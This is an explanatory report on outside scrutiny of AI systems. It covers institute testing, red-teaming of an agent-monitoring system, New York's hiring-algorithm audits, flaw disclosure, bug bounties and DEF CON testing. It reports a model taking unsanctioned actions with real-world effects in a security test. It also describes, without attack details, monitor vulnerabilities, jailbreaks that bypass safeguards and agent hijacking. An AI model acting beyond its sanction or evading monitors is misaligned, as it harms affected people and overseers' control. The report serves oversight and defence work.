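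An outside tester can also see behaviour that the company hasn't seen. On 4 August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of a security test, with effects on real people and organisations. Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in October alongside an independent report. The case also shows that outside testing carries risks. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its normal practice, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. It has since stopped allowing internet access in these tests.

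That summer, in a different exercise, OpenAI gave Rein, from METR, and Kaufman, from Redwood Research, deeper access to test the system that monitors its internal agents for misbehaviour. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the three weeks of testing. The two could read OpenAI's internal code and documents, and they interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. They found several new vulnerabilities and explained them to OpenAI in a 61-page internal report. The public account is much shorter, which is reasonable because somebody might still exploit the weaknesses.

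OpenAI has told METR that it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) notes that METR hasn't evaluated that claim. If the fixes work, this is the clearest case in this section of outsiders making a company's systems safer. A short return visit could settle whether they work, but OpenAI would have to agree to it.

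The effect of the Hugging Face investigation is harder to trace. OpenAI wrote its own report on the attack, based partly on the outsiders' findings, but the outsiders didn't see the report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its contents. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that OpenAI also announced changes to its research infrastructure, testing and monitoring. The outsiders' questions may have prompted some of these changes, and others may have come from OpenAI's own engineers, who had good reason to act after an attack on another company.

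## What happened when New York City required audits of hiring algorithms?

METR can review frontier AI companies only when they invite it to, but New York City has made some audits mandatory. Since July 2023, the city has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require such audits of commercial algorithms.

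### What the law requires

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to assess people for jobs or promotions based at a New York City office. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) says that the law covers early screening as well as final decisions, but not searches of a CV bank for people to invite to apply.

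The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. DCWP's rules limit this to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. The law therefore doesn't cover an employer that gives the tool's score and an interview equal weight. The duty falls on the employer, not on the company that made the tool, which may be based outside the city's jurisdiction.

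Under the final rules, an independent auditor can't work for the employer or the tool's vendor, can't have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and can't have a significant financial interest in either company. The first draft let a company's own staff do the audit if they hadn't worked on the tool. In DCWP's *Hearing Transcript Automated Employment Decision Tools*, one witness defends that provision, arguing that insiders often know the systems best. DCWP doesn't approve auditors, and employers still hire their own auditors. On the scale in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, that arrangement scores 2 out of 3 for control of the auditor.

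The employer must post a summary of the audit online, including the source of the data, the results for each group, and the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Candidates can ask for an alternative, but the employer has to provide one only if another law requires it, for instance because the candidate has a disability.

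Each violation carries a fine of $500 to $1,500 per day. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant. It also gives applicants no right to sue.

### How to calculate an impact ratio

The audit has to compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 60 of the men and 30 of the women. The selection rate is 60 ÷ 200 = 30% for men and 30 ÷ 150 = 20% for women. Each group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest rate among the groups, so the women's ratio is 20 ÷ 30, or about 0.67.

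The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women. For tools that score applicants without selecting anyone, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants.

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb American regulators have long used, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. In the example, the tool would have to select 36 women to reach 0.8. The rule isn't the legal test for discrimination, so a ratio above or below 0.8 doesn't settle a case.

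Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67 has complied and can keep using the tool under this law, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

### The search for audits

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues worked with 155 Cornell University students to find out how many employers were complying. Acting as job seekers, the students searched the websites and recruitment pages of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and gave employers a chance to correct mistakes. They confirmed that 18 employers had published audit reports and 13 had published notices, but only 11 had published both.

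These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It might still be looking for an auditor, or might never have heard of the law. It might also have an audit that it posted somewhere obscure or chose to hide. Employers can also send notices by email instead of posting them. Wright and colleagues could count employers that had complied but not violators, an uncertainty they call "null compliance." Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

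The sample was mainly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other parts of the job market. But a longer search also found few audits. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for every audit published up to November 2024 and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. The reports covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies.

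### What the published audits show

The audits that employers publish may show better results than the ones they withhold. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

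Gerchick and colleagues found that low ratios were more common, with at least one below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The two figures measure different things, because an audit may contain dozens of ratios and counts toward the 53% if even one is low. Neither figure covers unpublished audits.

Missing data makes even the published ratios hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown, and in several it was unknown for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if a tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* more applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) to (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*).

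Suppose another 50 applicants in the example above had left their sex blank. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 30 ÷ 200, or 15%, and their impact ratio would be 0.5. If the tool selected all 50 women, the rate would be 40% and the ratio 1.33. Under the worst assumption, 70% of the ratios across the published audits could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. If the unidentified applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure would be 28%.

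A few audits contain almost no information about the tool. The rules let employers use test data when they have too little real data, but set no standards for the test data. One audit used randomly generated scores, and another used test data that gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Employers can also pool their data, so a company may post an audit that mostly describes other companies' applicants.

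### How the city enforced it

DCWP relied on complaints, and in January 2024 a spokesman said it had received none, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the agency's first two years of enforcing the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. DCWP had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls to 311, the city's public hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP.

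The 17 problems were only potential violations, but the Comptroller's staff found them in the same material that DCWP had already reviewed, so the agency could have caught more by reading carefully. Cunningham and Witt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that the agency also had access to specialists in the city's technology office but didn't consistently use them.

DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, asking companies to demonstrate their tools. The mayor has since given the agency more money and staff, and its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. These changes make penalties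 under Local Law 144 more likely, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. As of mid-2025, however, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action.

### Why the law achieved so little

The law's narrow definition is one likely cause. Two employers can use identical software and have different duties, depending on how much weight each says it gives the score. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any tool that reduces applicants to a score or ranking, however the employer uses the result. This would cover more employers, but some would still have reasons to hide their audit results.

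An employer with a bad audit result has to choose between breaking the city's law and publishing evidence that a rejected applicant could use in court. At $1,500 a day, a continuous violation would cost at most $547,500 a year. Wright and colleagues argue that a discrimination case could cost far more. The first federal settlement over a hiring algorithm was smaller, at $365,000, but the employer also has to consider how likely each cost is, and with almost no enforcement, the expected fine was close to zero. Experts quoted by Law360 also blame the lack of legal protection for employers that publish their results. Such protection would encourage disclosure, though it could also shelter employers that keep using a biased tool.

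Relying on complaints made matters worse, because a rejected applicant rarely knows whether software was involved. The broken hotline only partly explains why there were so few complaints. If real callers fared like the Comptroller's test callers, DCWP would have received four times as many hotline complaints had every call been routed correctly, but that would still have been very few.

The impact ratio covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. The $365,000 settlement concerned software that rejected older applicants, and an audit under Local Law 144 wouldn't have measured that. Comparing how many applicants score above the median can also hide bias among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The women's impact ratio is 0.92, which is close to parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and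 15 of them are men, the women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

The law was probably weakened most by letting employers decide whether it covered them when they had an incentive to hide bad results. Better metrics would not fix this if employers didn't publish their audits, and applicants who don't know that a tool scored them can't use even a better hotline. Weak enforcement was a separate failure, since the Comptroller found that DCWP also missed problems in audits that employers had posted.

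### The case for the law

The law created a small auditing industry. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditors, which together had checked tools from 22 vendors. One audit firm, Eticas.ai, built software to automate the required tests. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe problems they had with the law's metrics and data, hoping that other cities and states will write better laws. They work for Eticas.ai and would gain from more audit requirements, but nobody had this kind of practical experience before the law.

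Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. One employer told the researchers it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs. That removes the risk of a biased algorithm, but it may return the decision to biased people, whose choices the law doesn't require anyone to audit. Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination overall.

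The published audits have also made it possible to criticise the law in detail. Gerchick and colleagues could find the random scores and missing data only because employers had to post something. But the auditing industry has grown without firm standards. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules largely let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Other places may not copy the audit requirement. Connecticut drew on New York's law for its own rules on hiring tools, but chose notices to applicants over mandatory bias audits.

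### Lessons for frontier AI

An audit law for frontier developers could largely avoid null compliance at the company level, because there are only a few such developers and a law can identify them by computing power and revenue. But the same problem could reappear inside each company if the developer decides which internal models count, or which updates are big enough to need a new audit. Outsiders would again be unable to tell whether a missing audit broke the law.

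New York's experience also supports assigning someone to recheck audits. The Comptroller rechecked DCWP's review of 32 companies, much as repeat pollution readings checked the work of Gujarat's auditors. Some New York employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so Gerchick and colleagues recommend that companies file every audit with the regulator, which would keep both old and new versions. Frontier developers could file full reports too, even if the public saw only a summary.

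Relying on complaints would work even worse for frontier AI. A rejected job applicant has been harmed and might suspect the cause, but if a company secures its most dangerous model poorly, there may be no victim to complain until someone steals the model.

The impact ratio has no counterpart in frontier AI. Hiring tools make thousands of similar decisions, so auditors can count the outcomes and compare them with a long-established rule of thumb. Nobody can calculate the risk of a catastrophe that way, so an audit of a frontier developer has to rest partly on judgment. The frontier auditor's job should be easier in one respect, because the developer has the training data and the model and can give the auditor access to both. New York's employers mostly lease their tools, so neither they nor their auditors can usually see the training data or how the model works internally.

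## How are flaws in AI models reported and fixed?

New York received few complaints about hiring tools partly because rejected applicants rarely knew that software had scored them. Even when people notice a flaw in an AI model, many don't know whom to tell. Software companies and security researchers have spent about thirty years developing a procedure for reporting software flaws, and most proposals for AI adapt it.

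### Coordinated disclosure in software

Suppose a student discovers that anyone on the internet can log in to a popular home router without a password. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* sets out what should happen next. The student reports the problem privately to the manufacturer, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce it. The manufacturer triages the report by checking that the problem is real and deciding how urgent it is relative to other reports. Engineers write and test a fix. The manufacturer and the student publish an advisory, usually with a CVE number, a shared identifier for the vulnerability. Each router remains vulnerable until its owner installs the update.

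In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four partner agencies advise companies to acknowledge a report within a set time, such as two or three business days, let the finder check the fix, and search their products for other weaknesses of the same kind. They also advise against silent fixes, because customers who haven't heard of a vulnerability are less likely to install the update.

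The student and the manufacturer also have to agree on how long to keep the problem secret. If they publish before there is a fix, attackers can use the information. But somebody else may find the same weakness if they wait too long, and every extra person who knows about it makes a leak more likely. Evidence that attackers are already exploiting the weakness is usually a good reason to publish sooner.

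A coordinator such as CERT/CC or CISA can step in if the finder is inexperienced, the manufacturer doesn't reply, or the two disagree. Coordinators are most useful when one weakness affects many companies. If the router's faulty code came from a supplier and ten manufacturers use it, there are twelve parties including the student, and 66 pairs who might need to talk. A coordinator only has to communicate with each of the twelve. It can also try to get everyone to publish on the same day, since the first manufacturer to release a fix shows attackers where to look in the other nine routers.

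### How AI flaws differ

Suppose a pharmacist asks a general-purpose chatbot what patients should do if they miss a dose of a blood thinner. The chatbot usually gives sound advice, but occasionally it advises doubling the next dose, which could cause dangerous bleeding.

The router either lets strangers in or it doesn't, but the chatbot's answer to the same question varies, so an engineer who asks once and gets a good answer has learned very little. The chatbot is also harder to fix. A programmer can often repair a router by changing a few lines of code, but no single line in a model produces the advice to double a dose. Cattell and colleagues list retraining the model, changing its design and redefining its purpose as possible remedies. Here the developer might partially retrain the model on extra examples about missed doses, or add a filter that blocks the bad answer. But extra training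 could change the model's answers to unrelated questions, and a filter that catches the pharmacist's wording might miss a patient's.

Outsiders also struggle to track AI flaws. Most companies run their chatbots on their own servers and can change them without customers noticing. Cattell and colleagues point out that users often can't see which version they are using, and can't reproduce a problem after the company has fixed it.

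The same flaw may appear in several companies' models. Longpre and Appel call such flaws "transferable" in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. They add that even listing the companies that need to know about a flaw is hard, because many products contain a general-purpose model without the public knowing.

The chatbot's bad advice isn't a security vulnerability, so the CVE catalogue has no obvious place for it. Even attacks on AI models have fitted the catalogue badly. Spring and Householder (2021), of CERT/CC, explored what would change if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers. Cattell and colleagues (2024) noted only two CVE entries for machine-learning systems. When a security firm found a way past Cylance's AI malware detector, CERT/CC published a note about the flaw, but the flaw got no CVE number.

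Publication also carries different risks. Once a patch for the router exists, describing the vulnerability is fairly safe, but an AI developer may never be sure that a fix is complete. This hardly matters in the pharmacist's case, because publishing the bad advice warns patients and doesn't help criminals. It matters much more for a jailbreak, an input that bypasses a model's safeguards. Publishing the exact wording would let anyone use it, and it might also work on other companies' models that have no fix yet.

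### A standard report and somewhere to send it

In a 2025 talk, *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre said that people who find flaws in AI models tend to tell nobody, email a single company, or post the flaw on social media before someone else does. A 2025 paper of the same name, by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposed borrowing three conventions from software security. People who find flaws would submit standard reports, and developers would run programmes to receive them and promise legal protection to researchers who followed the rules. The paper has 34 authors, from AI companies, universities, security firms and nonprofits.

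Longpre and Appel describe the main fields of the standard report. The pharmacist might fill them in like this:

| Field | Pharmacist's entry |
|---|---|
| System | The chatbot's name and version, used through its public website |
| Time | 3 and 4 November 2026 |
| Description | Sometimes tells patients to double the next dose of a blood thinner |
| How to reproduce it | The exact question, asked in a new conversation each time |
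| Policy it breaks | The developer's rule against dangerous medical advice |
| Frequency | 6 harmful answers in 50 trials |
| Tags for sorting | Health; needs no attacker; may affect other models |

A flaw report needs details of the system as well as the model's name, according to developers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted about the FLARE-AI reporting form. The same model may behave differently on a website, in another company's product or in a different mode.

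Longpre and Appel want developers to offer more than an email address for reporting flaws. People should be able to report anonymously and take part while engineers reproduce and fix the flaw. The programmes should also accept reports of safety and trustworthiness flaws, since many existing ones cover only security. Each developer would publish rules of engagement that tell researchers what they may do. Under CISA's guide for software, for example, researchers may go only as far as they need to confirm a weakness, and may not delete data or disrupt the service. An AI developer might add rules on how testers store any dangerous text that a model produces.

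For flaws that affect several companies, the 2025 paper proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center. The Center would pass each report to everyone who could help, including suppliers of training data, model developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. The public would learn of the report after a delay. The Center would set the delay for sensitive flaws and handle requests for more time. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) explains how the Center could sort reports by tag. For example, Meta might subscribe to every report about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency to every report about cybersecurity.

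### One report from finder to fix

Suppose the Center exists. The pharmacist asks the chatbot the same question 50 times, each in a new conversation, and gets 6 harmful answers, or 12%. With so few trials, the true rate could be quite different (the 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 24%). Even this rough figure makes the report much harder to dismiss. If the true rate is 12%, an engineer who tried the question five times would have a 53% chance of seeing no harmful answer, and might close the case. With 20 tries, that chance would fall to 8%.

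The pharmacist tries two other companies' chatbots, gets the same bad advice from one of them, and sends the Center a report. The Center's staff repeat the test and alert both developers. They also alert companies that build products on either model, including the maker of the hospital chatbot that drafts discharge letters, who might not have heard about the problem otherwise. Keeping the problem secret would protect nobody in this case, so the Center warns pharmacists and patients within days.

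The first developer quickly adds a filter and spends the next month training the model on better answers. It then repeats the test and gets 0 harmful answers in 50. The changes have almost certainly helped, because if the rate were still 12%, there would be only about a 1 in 600 chance of getting 50 clean answers. But if the rate were 6%, the chance would still be about 5%, so the developer can't confidently rule out rates of up to about 6%.

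A much lower rate could still be dangerous. If 10,000 people a day ask about missed doses, a 1% rate means 100 harmful answers a day. To rule out a rate of 1% with the same confidence, the developer needs about 300 trials without a harmful answer. It should also vary the wording, because repeating one question 300 times tests only that wording.

The second developer has since released a new version and can't reproduce the problem. The new version may be safe, or it may give the same bad advice when questions are worded slightly differently. The maker of the hospital chatbot wants to test the first developer's improved model before switching to it. Until it switches, patients are still at risk from the flaw, even though the first developer has announced a fix.

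### What exists in late 2026

Parts of this system now exist, but no organisation does all of the Center's job. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems for FLARE-AI and found that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all had channels for outside reports. Shared databases, such as the AI Incident Database and one run by the OECD, took reports about any company's AI.

These reporting systems aren't well coordinated. Their forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, and only two asked whether the finder had already gone public or was about to, although this helps a developer decide how quickly to act. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect the competitors' models too.

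FLARE-AI is the closest thing to the standard report. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be illegal even as evidence, so the site directs people to the right authorities instead of accepting it. The form has six required fields, but people can fill in up to 30. They can then download the report or send it to recipients from a list of dozens.

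Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that one recipient is CERT/CC's existing platform for software vulnerabilities. CERT/CC staff can alert the affected companies and issue CVE numbers, so CERT/CC already does part of the Center's work. But the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes the FLARE-AI website as a demo, and its creators left future research to test whether the site leads to more reports or faster fixes.

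Developers' own channels have gaps. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, most AI labs exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes entirely. Anthropic has opened an unpaid programme for jailbreaks that unlock the hacking abilities of its Fable 5 model. Researchers can take part without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish once they have agreed a date with Anthropic, and tell other companies with the same problem. The programme doesn't cover jailbreaks for other dangerous purposes, such as making biological weapons. OpenAI pays for some safety reports through a bounty that, as Baran notes, is separate from its security bounty.

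Government coordinators mostly handle security problems. Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025) describes a CISA playbook for sharing information about vulnerabilities in AI systems and attacks on them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed to it. In July 2026 the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerability reports. Its job is to coordinate finding and fixing vulnerabilities in software, although the June executive order behind it (Federal Register, 2026) calls it an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The pharmacist's report would therefore fall outside its scope.

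Industry groups have started to share information about incidents too. In 2024, after working with more than 15 companies, MITRE, a nonprofit that manages the CVE catalogue, opened a channel called AI Incident Sharing for attacks and accidents involving AI (MITRE, 2024). A newer alliance of more than 120 organisations has proposed a confidential channel that would also cover near misses and misbehaviour by AI agents. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined as of early August 2026.

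### When repairs can't keep up

Better reporting achieves little if nobody has time to deal with the reports. Some of the best evidence on this comes from ordinary software rather than AI models. AI now finds flaws in that software much faster than people can fix them.

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude models to search important software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports many of the findings to the maintainers of open-source projects, who are often volunteers, and keeps a public ledger. As of 2 November, the security company VulnCheck counted 217 vulnerabilities marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more that had been reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

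Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 patched vulnerabilities, more than VulnCheck does. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while VulnCheck counts only ledger entries with the status "fixed". Anthropic's figure is probably the better measure of repairs, but even by that count, most of the flaws remain unpatched. The dashboard's totals for May, which Openwall (2026) preserved, show that the backlog has grown.

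| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled. Some of the reports were only days old in November, so part of this backlog is not a sign of neglect.

Delays begin before maintainers receive a report. By November, Claude had found 37,966 possible vulnerabilities, and outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them. Anthropic (2026) calls human review "the rate limiting step". Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) offered projects free scans by the company's strongest models. Maintainers can choose to receive unchecked findings, but they must check those themselves.

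Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, shows how much work this can be. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), curl's maintainers decided that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic weren't vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had nine left to assess. Anthropic says that 94.2% of the findings checked by outside firms were real. Both results can be true because that rate covers only checked findings and, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains, includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix.

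Misjudged severity makes triage harder still, because an urgent label doesn't help anyone decide what to fix first if nearly every finding has one. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same findings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but Anthropic's own figures also show that human labour is the bottleneck.

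AI could help fix flaws too. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested how well ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 could patch six serious and complex vulnerabilities. The models rarely fixed a vulnerability completely without changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. These were hard cases, and newer models may do better, but somebody still has to check the patches.

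An AI developer should cope with flaw reports better than open-source volunteers do, because it has paid staff and controls its own product. But confirming a flaw in a model can take dozens of trials, and some fixes may have to wait for the next round of training.

### Floods, vague definitions and misuse

The most practical objection to easier reporting is that it would overwhelm developers with bad reports, as has already happened to the curl project. According to Cornelißen, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public since 26 October 2026, because of an "avalanche" of such reports.

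A form that sends one report to dozens of recipients could make such floods worse. Suppose people submit 1,000 reports a month, each goes to ten companies, and checking one takes an hour. The companies would spend 10,000 hours a month on checking. If a coordination centre checked each report once and forwarded only the valid ones, the first check would take 1,000 hours a month, or about six full-time staff. This is a strong argument for a centre that triages reports instead of just forwarding them, though it would need enough staff to avoid becoming a bottleneck. The centre could also ask reporters how often they can reproduce the flaw, which would discourage careless reports. But a patient who has seen one dangerous answer won't run 50 trials, so the centre should also accept simple reports and run the trials itself when the possible harm is serious.

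Another objection is that "flaw" is too vague. The FLARE-AI definition includes breaches of implicit policies, which could cover almost anything a critic dislikes. Cattell and colleagues prefer to define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. They want developers to document both in detail, and an independent panel to settle disputes. A developer could try to exclude medical errors by declaring that its chatbot isn't for medical use. To prevent this, Cattell and colleagues would extend the scope to common uses that the developer hadn't foreseen. If thousands of people ask the chatbot about medicines, the pharmacist's report would count.

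Reports of bias would still be hard to judge. A report may rest on an unrepresentative sample, and a developer may reject a valid report by citing statistics that outsiders can't check. Narrowing the definition of a flaw would avoid these disputes, but it would also exclude many of the harms that security programmes already miss. It seems better to have an independent panel with access to the developer's data judge the reports, if developers will accept its decisions.

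The most serious objection is that reported flaws could be misused. A central collection of unfixed flaws would attract thieves. FLARE-AI avoids this by not storing reports centrally, but a coordination centre would have to store them. Sharing a jailbreak with more companies also makes a leak more likely, and developers can't update copies of a model that people have already downloaded. But secrecy offers limited protection, because other people can discover the same jailbreak, and a finder with nowhere to report it may post it online.

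For each finding in its ledger, Anthropic publishes a hash, a code computed from the details of the report. Nobody can work out the details from the hash, but changing even one letter of them would produce a different hash. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash to check that they haven't changed. A coordination centre could do the same for dangerous jailbreaks. It could then prove that it had known the details of a jailbreak months before an attack, without having published the wording while the jailbreak still worked. To prove that it had also warned the developer, the centre would need a dated acknowledgement from the developer.

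## What do bug bounties and public testing events find?

People who report flaws in AI models are mostly unpaid. A bug bounty offers them money, which attracts skilled people who would otherwise work on something else. The company pays only for results, so a bounty can be a cheap way to find real problems. But the company usually decides what counts as a result, and people tend to look for the kinds of flaws it pays for.

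### How the terms steer the search

Suppose the maker of the hospital chatbot starts a bounty. The scope lists the systems testers may attack and the problems that count. The rules might require testers to use invented patients, to stop once they have confirmed a problem, and to keep it private until the maker has fixed it. Somebody then judges each report, rates it on a severity scale and sets the payment. Many companies use a platform such as HackerOne to handle the reports.

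Suppose the maker pays $10,000 for a way to read another patient's letter and $200 for a letter that omits a necessary drug warning. If a tester has a 5% chance of finding a leak in a day's work and a 50% chance of finding a missing warning, looking for leaks would earn an average of $500 a day and looking for missing warnings would earn $100. The tester will sensibly look for leaks, even if missing warnings hurt more patients. If the maker then receives ten reports of leaks and one of a missing warning, it can't conclude that leaks are more common.

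Rules about evidence also affect what bounties find. OpenAI's safety bounty, launched in March 2026, covers attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's AI agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). This threshold spares OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes an attack that works one time in five, which could do a lot of damage if tried on thousands of people.

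The severity of a flaw is harder to rank in an AI model than in ordinary software, which has an established scoring system. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model for almost three weeks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities the researchers had obtained from Fable 5, and the industry had no agreed way to describe how serious such a finding was.

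Anthropic has since published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It scores how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers could learn of it. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first measure gets the lowest rating regardless of its other scores. For example, a jailbreak that revealed a serious, unknown software flaw might have scored high in 2021, but it would score zero today if every security scanner can now find that flaw.

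Anthropic says the Amazon finding would score at or near zero on a scale it is drafting with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. That may be fair, but a developer has an obvious interest in a scale that rates such reports low. Involving partners makes the scale less one-sided, though all of them sell AI too. The draft does let reviewers raise a calculated score but not lower it.

### Why unsafe behaviour needs judges

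An engineer can usually check a security report by repeating the attack. OpenAI's security bounty rewarded reports of 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Bias is harder to judge. For example, a tester might report that a chatbot writes warmer job references for men than for women. To assess the report, the company needs a written policy on which differences are unacceptable, and a judge who can tell whether the tester compared enough references and kept everything else the same. A standard report form can collect this evidence, but someone still has to decide whether it proves a flaw. Without a written policy, two judges could reach opposite conclusions about the same report, and testers wouldn't know what to look for.

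In 2021, Twitter ran what it billed as the industry's first bounty for algorithmic bias. Users had complained that its tool for cropping photos favoured white faces over Black ones, and Twitter's own tests confirmed that the tool treated people unequally. The challenge was open to anyone with a HackerOne account and ran from 30 July to 6 August (Twitter, 2021). Tech Brew (2021) reports that participants received the code behind the tool and that the prizes totalled $7,000.

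The winners of Twitter's algorithmic bias bounty found biases that were not in the original complaints. The Next Web's *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021) describes some of them. Twitter's staff had studied the tool closely and still missed these problems, which is good evidence that a varied group of outsiders can help find bias. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* reaches much the same conclusion.

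However, Twitter had little to lose, because it had begun to phase out automatic cropping that May, before the challenge opened. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* points out that the cropping tool was relatively unimportant and that people could already test it by posting pictures. Opening the algorithm that chose which posts people saw would have been a much bigger step. The five winners received an average of $1,400, which is not much for skilled work.

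### Two summers at DEF CON

DEF CON, a large annual hacking conference in Las Vegas, hosted a much bigger test in August 2023. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports that 2,244 people tested language models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They sent an average of about 74 messages each. Mislove (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, described it for the White House as the first public event of its kind.

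Participants chose from a board of challenges that, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), covered false information, privacy and harm to society. CyberScoop concluded that the event had exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems. But as ITPro Today notes, the organisers didn't claim in their later report to settle how common such failures are, or whether some of them were really failures. A contest like this can't measure how often ordinary users encounter failures, because everyone in it is trying to cause them. The number of successful attempts also depends on how hard the organisers made the challenges.

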